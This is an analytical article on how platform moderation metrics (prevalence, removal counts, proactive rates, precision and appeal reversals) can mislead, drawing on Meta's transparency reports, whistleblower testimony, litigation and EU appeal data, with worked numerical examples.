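In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying and harassment on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and changes to review workflows, which affected how labellers judged the samples. The next quarter, prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta gave the same explanation.

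That last rise gives a rough idea of how much labelling can matter. If neither the true prevalence nor the false positive rate changed, a rise from 0.065% to 0.10%, the midpoints of the two ranges, means that recall rose by about half. Even if the newly trained labellers caught every violation, the earlier ones caught at most 65%.

The same rise would also occur if recall stayed constant and the false positive rate increased by about 0.035 percentage points, or one extra mistake in about 2,900 permitted views. Meta describes the change as an improvement in labelling, but the two published ranges are consistent with either explanation.

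A platform can separate the effect of a new procedure from a change in content by labelling the same sample with both the old and new procedures. If the old procedure gives 0.065% and the new one gives 0.10% on the same views, the content cannot have caused the difference. Pinterest records which version of the policy, instructions and model produced each label, and periodically relabels old samples so that figures from different periods remain comparable.

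Technical faults can also change the figures. In 2024 Meta found an error in a database query that had slightly inflated its estimate of fake accounts on Facebook for the first quarter. It also fixed a fault that had put a small amount of irrelevant data into its samples of views without significantly affecting the results.

### When the rules change

Prevalence depends on the policy in force at the time, so a platform can lower the figure by permitting more content. In January 2025 Meta announced changes to allow more speech, including narrower definitions of some violations. It also stopped searching for less serious violations and began relying on users to report them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that prevalence had "remained largely unchanged for most problem areas".

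SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, says this comparison is misleading because Meta measured the later figure against looser rules. Suppose 0.10% of views broke the old hate speech policy, and the new policy permits 40% of that material. Prevalence under the new policy is 0.06%. If views of everything the old policy banned then grow by 50%, prevalence rises to 0.09%. A reader comparing 0.10% with 0.09% would conclude that people were seeing slightly less of this material, although they were seeing 50% more.

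SMEX also argues that a platform that looks for fewer violations will find fewer, which makes small rises in prevalence look less serious than they are. This objection is weaker because labellers judge a random sample of views, whether or not anyone has detected or reported the content. Less detection should increase measured prevalence, since violations stay up for longer. The change in definitions is the main obstacle to comparing the figures, and Meta could remove it by labelling the same sample under both the old and new rules.

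UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) describes a survey by the advocacy groups UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD of 7,000 active users of Meta's services, mainly women and LGBTQ people. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks*, 92% of respondents were concerned about increasing harmful content and felt less protected from it. Meta declined to comment on the survey. The result is evidence of how people in the groups most affected by the new rules felt about them, but because the survey focused on those groups, it cannot show how exposure changed among users as a whole.

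### What an average over views hides

Even with perfect labels and constant rules, prevalence leaves out much of what determines harm. It counts mild and severe violations of a policy equally, and it doesn't show how views of violating content are spread across users. On a platform where everyone sees 2,000 posts a week and prevalence is 0.05%, the average user sees one violating post a week. If chance alone decides who sees them, about 63% of users will see at least one that week. But prevalence would still be 0.05% if the same 1% of users each saw 100 violating posts a week and everyone else saw none.

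A serious problem in a small country can also go unnoticed in a worldwide figure. Suppose a country accounts for 1% of a platform's views, and prevalence there rises tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%, during a period of ethnic violence. If prevalence elsewhere stays at 0.05%, the worldwide figure rises only to 0.0545%. Meta publishes its ranges to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, so the change might not be visible. Separate estimates by country or age group would reveal such differences, but each estimate would need enough labelled violations.

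Meta also leaves private messages out of its samples. Some kinds of abuse, such as unwanted sexual advances, can happen largely in private messages, so a company could measure prevalence accurately everywhere it sampled and still miss most of this abuse.

### Meta's survey of bad experiences

Meta has also asked users directly about harm. Its researchers developed a survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), and gave it to almost 240,000 Instagram users, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. The results became public largely through litigation and through Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had led work on user safety at Facebook and returned as a consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team from 2019 to 2021.

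Béjar raised the findings with Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in 2021 and described them to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023. Rappler's *Whistleblower tells US Congress Meta failed in protecting teens' safety* quotes the figures he gave for users aged 13 to 15. Of these users, 21.8% said they had been bullied in the previous seven days, 39.4% said they had compared themselves negatively with others in that period, and 24.4% said they had received unwanted advances. The research team later revised the last figure to 13%.

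Béjar returned to the subject in August 2026, as a witness in a case that 29 states had brought against Meta. According to UNN's *Whistleblower claimed that teenagers encountered harmful content hundreds of times more often* (2026), which relays a BBC report, he contrasted a published figure of 0.01% to 0.02% for graphic and violent content with survey results 100 to 400 times higher. That implies that between 1% and 8% of the teenagers surveyed reported seeing such content.

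UNN describes the 0.01–0.02% as the risk of a teenager encountering this content. Prevalence does not measure that risk. It is a share of views, and a teenager who sees hundreds of posts has hundreds of chances to encounter a violation. If a share p of views is violating and violations are spread evenly, the probability of seeing at least one in n views is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If prevalence is 0.015%, someone who sees 100 posts in a week has about a 1.5% chance of encountering a violation, roughly 100 times the prevalence. Someone who sees 400 has about a 6% chance, roughly 400 times the prevalence. If the survey question covered a week, as those on bullying and unwanted advances did, counting people over a week instead of single views could alone produce a gap of the size Béjar described.

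The survey and the prevalence figures differ in other ways as well:

| | Published prevalence | Survey figures that Béjar cited |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A single view | A person, over seven days for the 2023 figures |
| Who decides what counts | Labellers applying Meta's policy | The user who had the experience |
| People covered | Users of all ages | Teenagers, aged 13 to 15 in the 2023 figures |
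| Main sources of error | Sampling, labelling mistakes | Memory, wording, who chooses to answer |

Users and labellers can disagree about what counts as bullying. A remark that seems harmless to a stranger can be part of a campaign against the person who receives it, and a labeller applying the policy may not have the context to recognise this. A teenager may also call a single rude comment bullying when it breaks no rule. Negative comparison, the most common of the three experiences in the 2023 figures, usually involves posts that no policy prohibits, such as photographs of attractive people or expensive holidays.

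The survey counted people who said they had been targets of bullying, whereas prevalence counts all views of bullying posts, including those by bystanders. An abusive comment that only its target reads would add one view to the prevalence calculation, however much distress it caused.

A prevalence of 0.015% and a survey result of 6% can therefore both be right, and neither can be used to check the other. The survey figures are uncertain, as the revision from 24.4% to 13% shows, but no plausible survey error would bring them down to a few hundredths of a percent. Prevalence is the better measure of how well Meta keeps prohibited content out of people's feeds, while the survey is better for learning how many teenagers have bad experiences, including experiences that Meta's rules do not cover. "User reach", the share of people who see at least one violation, would close part of the gap between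 the two figures, because it counts people as the survey does but still applies the platform's policy.

Meta rejects the accusation that it hid the extent of harm. After Béjar's Senate testimony, it said it was committed to protecting young people and pointed to its support for the surveys he had cited. At the 2026 trial, its lawyer Paul Schmidt argued that the company had tried to address the risks to teenagers and had not deceived the public about them (NPR, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). Meta also argued that the states had taken evidence out of context (IBTimes UK, *Meta Under Fire After Whistleblower Claims*). In these replies, Meta defends its conduct as a whole but does not address whether readers would mistake prevalence for a measure of teenagers' experiences.

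### How courts have treated the contrast

That question was part of the states' case. In a December 2025 letter to the court, quoted by MLex (2025), the attorneys general accused Meta of promoting one metric "while suppressing an internal survey presenting a conflicting view". They argued that Meta's public statements were misleading given what it left out, not that it had a general duty to publish its research. On this theory, a correctly calculated prevalence figure could still contribute to deception if Meta presented it as evidence of how safe teenagers were.

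In April 2026, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in California, refused to hear arguments on the deception claims because the parties had not given her a list of the statements the states considered deceptive, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta summary judgment motions halted over missing statements* (2026). In June she denied Meta's request to decide those claims without a trial because she found genuine factual disputes that a jury should resolve, as The Next Web's *Judge clears states to try claim that Meta hooked children* reported. Her ruling meant that the states had enough evidence to proceed with the claims, which is a much lower standard than proving that Meta had misled anyone.

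Meta settled with the states during the trial in August 2026, before the jury reached a verdict. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. The settlement left open whether it is deceptive to publish a low prevalence figure while withholding a survey that found widespread bad experiences.

Massachusetts brought a separate case in state court, where Meta argued that it was protected by Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which gives websites immunity for their handling of content that other people post. In April 2026 the state's highest court unanimously held that this immunity does not cover allegations that Meta lied about Instagram's safety, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta Must Face Massachusetts Youth Addiction Lawsuit* (2026) reported. The court let the case continue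 but did not decide whether the allegations were true. The ruling matters for published safety metrics because, under this reading of the law, immunity for users' posts does not extend to a platform's own public statements about safety.

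## Removal counts and proactive detection rates

Platforms can calculate content actioned and the proactive rate from their enforcement records, without labelling a sample. The proactive rate is the share of actioned items that the platform found before users reported them. Neither figure includes violations the platform missed.

### How Meta counts removals

A removal count depends on what the platform treats as one item. According to Meta's *Content actioned*, removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five items, one for each photo and one for the post. The same removal on Instagram would count as one. If a post breaks several rules, Meta counts it under only one of them, usually the most severe.

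The count leaves out a lot of enforcement. Meta does not include posts and accounts it blocks as someone tries to create them. Counting them would probably add millions a day to its figures for spam and fake accounts. When Meta disables an account or group, all its content disappears, but Meta counts only the items it reviewed and explicitly acted on. A platform that got better at stopping spammers before they posted could therefore report fewer removals.

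The formula for the proactive rate is

proactive rate = items found and acted on before a user reported them / all items acted on

Meta's *Proactive rate* explains that a user report counts only for the specific thing reported. If someone reports a Page and Meta finds a violating post on it, Meta counts the post as found proactively unless someone also reported that post, so some posts counted as proactive were found after a user report.

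These figures have no sampling error, but they can still be wrong. After finding a discrepancy in its accounting, Facebook (2019) corrected the removal counts and proactive rates it had reported for three quarters. Meta later changed how it calculates the proactive rate and published old and new values for the second half of 2022 so that readers could compare them.

Facebook featured both figures prominently in its reports, where they suggested rapid progress. Its report for the second quarter of 2021 listed long-term trends at the top, including a more than fifteenfold increase in hate speech removals and a proactive rate above 90% in 12 of 13 policy areas. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Fortune (2021) that Facebook had an interest in overstating how well its technology worked if that would deflect regulation.

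### Why a removal count can rise

If people post more violations, removals rise even when enforcement is no better. Suppose violations double from 1,000 to 2,000 and the platform catches 80% of them both times. It removes 1,600 items instead of 800, but it also leaves 400 up instead of 200.

Better detection also raises the count. Hate speech removals on Instagram rose from about 808,000 in the first quarter of 2020 to 3.3 million in the second. AdExchanger reported that Facebook attributed the rise mainly to its automated systems, but the count would have risen just as much if users had posted four times as much hate speech. Technical fixes can raise the count too. Facebook acted on 16.8 million items about suicide and self-injury in the second quarter of 2021, up from 5.1 million, because a fix let it catch violations it had previously missed.

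Broader rules make more content subject to enforcement. In India, Meta restricted 5.44 million items under local law in the first half of 2026, up from 41,400 in the previous six months. Hindustan Times' *Meta's India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026) links the increase to government rules that took effect in February. Meta reports these restrictions separately from removals under its own policies, but a change to those policies could affect its removal count in the same way.

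A single wave of spam can dominate both figures. In Meta's example, spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Once Meta detects the link, it removes all 10 million, and content actioned spikes whether people saw the posts a few times or thousands of times. If a platform normally acts on 1 million items a month and finds 60% of them before users report them, catching all of this spam first would raise the proactive rate to 10.6 million out of 11 million, or 96%. The rate would fall back to 60% the next month, although the software had not changed.

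Meta warns against using its "content actioned" metric to measure how effectively it finds violations. The same caution applies to the number of users an AI company bans from its assistant.

### How the proactive rate can rise as enforcement gets worse

Suppose 1,000 posts break a platform's rules in each of two years, and every post the platform removes does break the rules. In the second year, the platform's software finds fewer of these posts, and the platform makes it harder for users to report them.

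| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found first by software | 600 | 400 |
| Found through user reports | 200 | 20 |
| Missed | 200 | 580 |
| **Proactive rate** | 600 / 800 = 75% | 400 / 420 = 95% |
| **Recall** | 800 / 1,000 = 80% | 420 / 1,000 = 42% |

The proactive rate rises by 20 percentage points while the number of missed violations almost triples. The rate depends only on the share of found violations that software detected, so a platform that found 19 violations by software and one through a user report would also have a proactive rate of 95%, even with a recall of 2%.

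Better enforcement can lower the proactive rate. If easier reporting had led users to report another 150 violations in year one, recall would have risen to 95% and the proactive rate would have fallen to 63%. Meta acknowledges that its rate may go down when user reporting improves.

The rate also doesn't measure how long detection takes. If a million people see a post and nobody reports it, the platform can remove it a month later and still count it as a proactive find. Mistaken removals also count as proactive. If the software in year two also removed 380 permitted posts, the proactive rate would rise to 780 / 800, or 97.5%.

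### The 2021 dispute over Facebook's hate speech figures

In 2021, Facebook's published proactive rate for hate speech was over 97%, while its employees estimated that the company removed only a few per cent of the hate speech on the platform. The estimates became public through documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, copied before she left. Her lawyers used the documents to allege, in complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that Facebook had misled investors.

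In mid-2019, a senior engineer and research scientist at Facebook estimated that its automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech that broke its rules. He thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021, another team put the share at 3–5%, and estimated that the systems removed 0.6% of content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. The Wall Street Journal reported these estimates that October, in an article partly reproduced by Fox Business as *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*.

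The SEC complaints also quote an employee who wrote that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of the hate speech posted, and called this estimate optimistic, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*. The estimate is based on posts and the Journal's figures on views, so the two could differ if the posts Facebook removed were viewed more or less often than those it missed.

Guy Rosen, by then Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that critics were using the wrong metric. He wrote that hate speech accounted for about 0.05% of views, down by almost half over the previous three quarters. Facebook removed content automatically only when it was highly confident it broke the rules, because a lower threshold would catch more posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. When it was less sure, it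 could show the content to fewer people or stop recommending the groups that posted it. These measures reduce prevalence without adding to the removal count.

The figures measured different things:

| Figure | What it is a share of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 97% | Hate speech that Facebook removed | Items it found before users reported them |
| 3–5% | Views of hate speech | Views of posts that automated systems removed |
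| Less than 5% | Hate speech posted | Hate speech that Facebook deleted |
| 0.05% | All views on Facebook | Views of hate speech |

A platform can have a high proactive rate, low recall and low prevalence at the same time. Suppose users publish a million hateful posts and the platform removes 40,000, of which software finds 38,800 before users report them. The proactive rate is 97% and recall is 4%. If the million posts receive 50 million of the platform's 100 billion views, prevalence is 0.05%.

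Rosen was right that prevalence better measures how much hate speech people see. He also conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but he did not estimate the share of hate speech that Facebook removed. Prevalence can be low even if that share is small, because most views on a large platform are of ordinary posts. The share removed, or recall, matters even when Facebook limits who sees a post, because, as the Journal noted, Facebook does not punish accounts for posts it only demotes.

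Facebook's treatment of user reports may also have raised its proactive rate. According to the Journal, in 2019 the company cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which inflated the technology's apparent success. This resembles year two of the example, except that Facebook's detection was also improving. The rate for hate speech was 23.6% when Facebook first published it. Removals also grew enormously over the period, and a drop in user reports could not have caused that growth.

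The worldwide proactive rate can also be high even if the software barely works in some languages. One of Haugen's complaints quotes an internal document on anti-Muslim posts in India, which says that Facebook never flagged or acted on much of this content because it lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. Posts that nobody finds are in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the proactive rate, so they cannot lower it.

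The proactive rate is easy to misread. For hate speech on Facebook, it is the share of removed content that the company found before users reported it, and Facebook reported a rate of 95% for the second quarter of 2020. Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress that year that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). His figure is close to the proactive rate, but that rate does not measure how much of the hate speech Facebook found was removed.

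Civil rights groups and academics doubted that the rate showed progress. Rashad Robinson, president of Color of Change, complained that Facebook would never "show their work" (ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech*). Rosen pointed to a planned audit by the accounting firm EY of whether Facebook measured and reported its metrics accurately. But an auditor could confirm that a 97% proactive rate was correct without learning how much hate speech the company had missed.

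### Removals after Meta's 2025 policy changes

Removals fell after Meta narrowed some of its rules in January 2025 and began relying on users to report less serious violations. Meta also switched off some error-prone automated systems and required more confidence before removing content. It acted on about 5.8 million hateful items on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024. That number fell to 3.4 million in the next quarter, the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). In the third quarter of 2025, it was 1.2 million, 79% lower than before the changes. On Instagram, the number fell from 7.4 million to 2 million over the same period.

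An Australian royal commission on antisemitism examined these figures in July 2026. Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission* reported that Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, told the commission he did not know whether the switch to user reports explained the whole decline. He accepted that Meta might leave some violating content up because nobody reported it, but said the company was monitoring this carefully.

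The proactive rate also fell. Social Media Today reported declines of 12% for bullying and 7% for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025. By the third quarter, the rate for bullying was down 20%, and the publication inferred that users were seeing more violating content. The rate alone doesn't show this, because it would also fall if users reported more violations and Meta acted on them.

User reports do not seem to have filled the gap, though. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) compared the six months before the changes with the six months after. Automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Even if Meta had removed one item for every user report after the changes, it would have replaced only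 a fifth of the lost automatic removals.

The effect of a 79% fall in removals depends on what share of rule-breaking posts Meta was removing before. Suppose 1,000 posts break an unchanged rule each quarter. If Meta initially removed 5% of them, as the 2021 documents suggest, a 79% cut in removals would increase the number left up from 950 to about 990, or 4%. If it initially removed 80%, the number left up would rise from 200 to 832, more than four times as many. Meta does not publish its recall, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to reality. Meta also narrowed its rules, so some of the fall may come from posts it now permits.

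Prevalence gives some indication of how more cautious enforcement affects users. On Facebook, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to reduce wrongful removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a further rise that quarter to the company's changes to reduce mistakes.

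Meta said the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). The company was responding to CCDH's finding that abusive Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives had risen from 24,000 to 78,000 in the six months after the changes. The total number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the abusive share rose from about 1.1% to 1.4%, and most of the increase came from the larger number of comments. The share containing threats grew faster, from 0.08% to 0.14%, while the share involving bullying and harassment was unchanged at 0.71%.

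CCDH labeled the comments using AI models that were about 79% accurate, so these shares are approximate. Meta had also begun recommending more political content, which probably explains part of the growth in comments. The lawmakers still received about three times as much abuse, but the comments they receive are too small and unusual a part of Facebook to show whether prevalence rose across the platform.

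The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested Instagram's user reporting by flagging 253 accounts and posts as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 19 of them and said it lacked the capacity to review 20 of the reports, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). The ADL chose the items, so the low removal rate may partly reflect disagreement over what breaks Meta's rules. The 20 unreviewed reports are clearer evidence of a problem, because a system that depends on user reports needs enough capacity to review them.

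### When removal counts and proactive rates are useful

Removal counts measure workload. A platform needs to know how many items it acts on so it can plan for reviews and appeals, and outsiders need the number to know how many decisions an error rate applies to.

Counts can also show sudden changes sooner than prevalence can, because they do not depend on labelling. In early 2025, a bug caused removals for organised hate on Facebook to fall, and Meta later fixed it. These violations are so rare that they might hardly affect a prevalence estimate, but an unexplained drop in removals gives engineers a reason to look for a fault.

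The proactive rate is most useful for harms that users seldom report. People who exchange child sexual abuse material have no reason to report each other, and a child may be unable to. Meta acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026 and found over 97% of them proactively, according to The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026). When reports are scarce, the rate will be high even if the software misses most violations, so 97% is weak evidence of good detection. The figure does show that nearly all of this enforcement depends on Meta searching for the material, and that relying on user reports would leave most of it up.

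Meta now gives removal counts and proactive rates less prominence in its main enforcement report. It still publishes them for individual policies, but the latest edition's key takeaways cover precision and prevalence. Meta still leads with removal counts and proactive rates in some newer areas. In March 2026, for example, it announced that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, but it gave no estimate of how many scam ads people saw.

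## Wrongful removals, precision and appeal reversals

Removal counts and proactive rates include mistakes. A platform can estimate how many removals were wrong by relabelling a random sample of them, or by counting how often it reverses removals on appeal. Using appeals takes little extra work because users send them in anyway. But the people who appeal are not a random sample, so the share of appeals that succeed can be several times higher or lower than the share of removals that were wrong.

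### Relabelling a sample of removals

Meta uses relabelling to estimate its precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, its estimates were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, the averages were around 91% and 92%, so the share of Instagram removals that were mistakes had fallen from as much as 13% to about 8%.

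Meta's explanation of the metric contains an error. In an example where precision is 98% to 99%, Meta writes that 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items were "incorrectly identified as violating". It should have written "correctly", because only 100 to 200 would be mistakes. The measurement covers most enforcement actions under the Community Standards, but not all, so the averages could change when Meta adds the rest.

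Labelling errors distort precision less than they distort prevalence, because violations are common among removed items. Suppose 90% of removals are correct, and labellers recognise 97% of the violations but wrongly confirm 10% of the wrongful removals. Measured precision is 0.97 × 90% + 0.10 × 10%, or 88.3%, close to the true figure. The error grows as enforcement improves. If 99% of removals were correct, the same labellers would measure 96.1%, and the platform would overestimate its wrongful removals almost fourfold.

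### Counting mistakes by type of violation

Meta calls its estimated count of wrongful removals the false positive volume. It calculates the count separately for each type of violation and adds up the results:

false positive volume = Σ removals × (1 − precision)

Meta says it acts on hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. Its overall precision therefore mostly reflects its precision on spam. The table uses invented precision figures to show why this matters.

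| | Removals | Precision | Wrongful removals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam | 200 million | 95% | 10 million |
| Violence and incitement | 8 million | 70% | 2.4 million |
| Both | 208 million | 94% | 12.4 million |

Applying the overall precision of 94% to violence and incitement would give about 0.5 million wrongful removals, a fifth of the true number. The total would also be wrong if the platform relabelled equal numbers of items from each category and took a plain average. It would then get a precision of 82.5% and 36 million mistakes, three times the true number. Calculating each category separately avoids both errors if the platform has enough labels for each one. When a category has too few, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group, so its estimates for rare violations may partly reflect other kinds of content.

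Overall precision can also change when accuracy within each category stays the same. If spam removals in the example fell to 20 million, overall precision would drop from 94% to 88%, even though the number of wrongful removals would fall from 12.4 million to 3.4 million. The rise in Instagram's precision could similarly come from better decisions, a different mix of removals, or both.

For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and more than 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Together, these come to about 570,000 wrongful removals a day. Short failures can be hard to see in a quarterly total, though. If the bug of late 2025 had doubled Meta's mistakes for three days, it would have raised that quarter's total by only about 3%.

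### One error rate with two denominators

Meta's two error rates for that quarter, less than 0.1% of all content and about one in ten removals, count the same mistakes as shares of different totals. The first rate is so low mainly because Meta removes very little content. Its precision and false positive volume imply at least 490 million removals across the two services that quarter. Meta says people produced "hundreds of billions" of items. If the number was 200 billion, Meta removed about 0.25% of them, and wrongly removed about 0.03%. At that volume, even if 40% of its removals had been mistakes, Meta would still have wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content.

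Someone who wants to know how likely their next post is to be removed by mistake needs the first figure, while someone whose post Meta has just removed needs the second. The second also better measures how carefully Meta removes content, because it excludes posts that were never at risk of removal.

### Why appeals give a different answer

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. Users appeal 30% of the wrong removals (30 appeals) and 5% of the 900 correct ones (45 appeals). The platform reverses the 30 wrong removals and upholds the other 45.

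It therefore receives 75 appeals and reverses 30 removals, which is 40% of appeals (30 / 75) and 3% of all removals (30 / 1,000). The appeal figure is four times the true error rate of 10%, and the removal figure is less than a third of it.

In general, let e be the share of removals that are wrong. Let a be the share of wrongly removed posts whose owners appeal, and b the share of rightly removed posts whose owners appeal. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, then

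reversals / appeals = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

reversals / removals = e × a

A platform that knew a could divide the second figure by it to get the error rate (3% / 0.30 = 10%). But to learn a, it would have to relabel a random sample of removals to find out how many wrongly removed posts nobody appealed, and that sample would already give it the error rate.

The next table keeps the true error rate at 10% of 1,000 removals and changes only the appeals.

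| | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals | Share of removals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 75 | 30 | 40% | 3% |
| Easier to appeal: 60% of wrongly and 30% of rightly removed posts | 330 | 60 | 18% | 6% |
| Harder to appeal: 10% and 1% | 19 | 10 | 53% | 1% |
| Original appeals, but reviewers correct only half the mistakes | 75 | 15 | 20% | 1.5% |

When appealing becomes easier, the platform corrects twice as many mistakes, but its reversal rate falls from 40% to 18% of appeals. A low reversal rate can mean that the platform makes few mistakes, that many people appeal without good grounds, or that reviewers tend to confirm the original decision. The last is more likely if the same reviewers, or people with the same training and instructions, decide the appeal, because a reviewer who misunderstood the policy the first time will probably misunderstand it again.

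Reversal rates also depend on who appeals. A business that loses sales when a platform removes its post has a strong reason to contest the decision. Someone who posted a passing joke may not bother, and a spammer with thousands of accounts can create more instead of appealing.

Platforms control how easy it is to appeal. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached its obligation to let Facebook and Instagram users effectively challenge moderation decisions (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). If obstacles discouraged users from appealing wrongful removals, Meta's count of reversals would understate its mistakes.

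### Complaints to Facebook in the EU

Under the Digital Services Act, users can contest a platform's decisions through an internal complaints process, and large platforms publish the outcomes. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions since the law began to apply, and platforms had reversed 30% of them. The Commission does not give the total number of decisions, so readers cannot tell from the 30% how often platforms were wrong.

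Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) shows that Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and other unpaid items in the EU in the first half of 2025. It received 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,034 items, equal to 35% of the complaints and 3.3% of the removals. These proportions are close to those in the worked example. Some complaints concern removals from earlier periods, so the totals do not track the same items from removal to decision.

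| Type of violation | Removals | Complaints, as share of removals | Restored, as share of complaints | Restored, as share of removals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 10.94 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 0.59 million | 24% | 54% | 12.8% |
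| All types | 23.80 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

Facebook restored the same share of removals for cybersecurity as for hate speech, but its cybersecurity enforcement looks much worse when judged by the share of appeals that succeeded. Few people appealed cybersecurity removals and nearly all of them won, while many people appealed hate speech removals and most lost. Neither measure shows which area had more mistakes, because nobody knows how many of the removals without appeals Facebook should also have reversed.

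The last column can sometimes give a minimum error rate. If all the restored fraud items were removed by mistake, about 13% or more of fraud removals were wrong. Meta cautions, however, that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". Relabelling put Facebook's worldwide error rate at just under 10% in the following quarter. If the EU rate was similar, complaints led Facebook to correct about a third of its wrongful removals there.

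Reversal rates for account bans depend even more on who appeals. Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU in those six months, almost all for breaching its rules on account integrity. The number of complaints was only 3.5% of the number of terminations. Facebook restored 861,537 accounts, which is 23% of complaints and 0.8% of terminations. If most of the banned accounts were fakes whose bans nobody would appeal, the 0.8% figure is a poor measure of how often Facebook bans real people by mistake.

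Meta also uses restored items to indicate the accuracy of its automated systems. Its "automation overturn rate", the share of automatically actioned items that it later restored, was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta breaks the rate down by language for ordinary content on Facebook, where it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The rate was 10.7% in English and 23.1% in Italian.

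All 24 languages had higher rates than the combined 4.1%, which also covers Instagram and is not limited to ordinary content. A reader who saw only the combined rate would not expect Facebook to reverse more than a fifth of its automated actions in Italian, Spanish and Dutch. But the rates do not prove that Facebook's software is twice as error-prone in Italian as in English, because Italian speakers may be more likely to complain.

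Appeals are more useful for detecting that a system may have a problem. Meta monitors how many users appeal each automated system's decisions and how many of them win. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate, and if the system is an AI classifier, they may send a sample of its recent decisions to human labellers. Before a new system goes live, Meta has it log the actions it would have taken, without taking them, and reviewers check those decisions. In both cases, Meta relies on relabelling to measure the system's accuracy.

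### Disputes decided outside the platform

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, which avoids having a platform review its own decisions. The European Commission reported that these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers the year to March 2026 in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its staff judge whether a platform followed its own policies, but platforms do not have to comply with their decisions. In one case, Facebook removed an artistic nude by a Czech photographer even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so.

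The centre reviewed the content in 2,907 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. It overturned 52% of the disputed removals (55% for Facebook, 49% for TikTok and 47% for Instagram) and 63% of the disputed decisions to leave up content that a user had reported.

These percentages depend heavily on which disputes people bring. Almost half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. The centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those cases and 48% of the others. If campaign groups had brought fewer hate speech disputes, the overall disagreement rate would have been lower even if platforms had behaved the same way.

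The cases the centre could not review are a bigger problem. In another 7,378 disputes, the platform did not provide the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting those decisions as reversals would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. Most of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, of which it overturned 35%. Nobody outside the platforms knows whether the other suspensions were more or less justified than the ones it reviewed.

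Successful disputes are also rare compared with removals. The centre overturned 187 of Facebook's removals in a year, while Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU in six months. The 55% overturn rate therefore cannot be used to estimate Facebook's error rate. It does show that independent reviewers often disagree with platforms in contested cases, which a platform's own appeals process cannot show.

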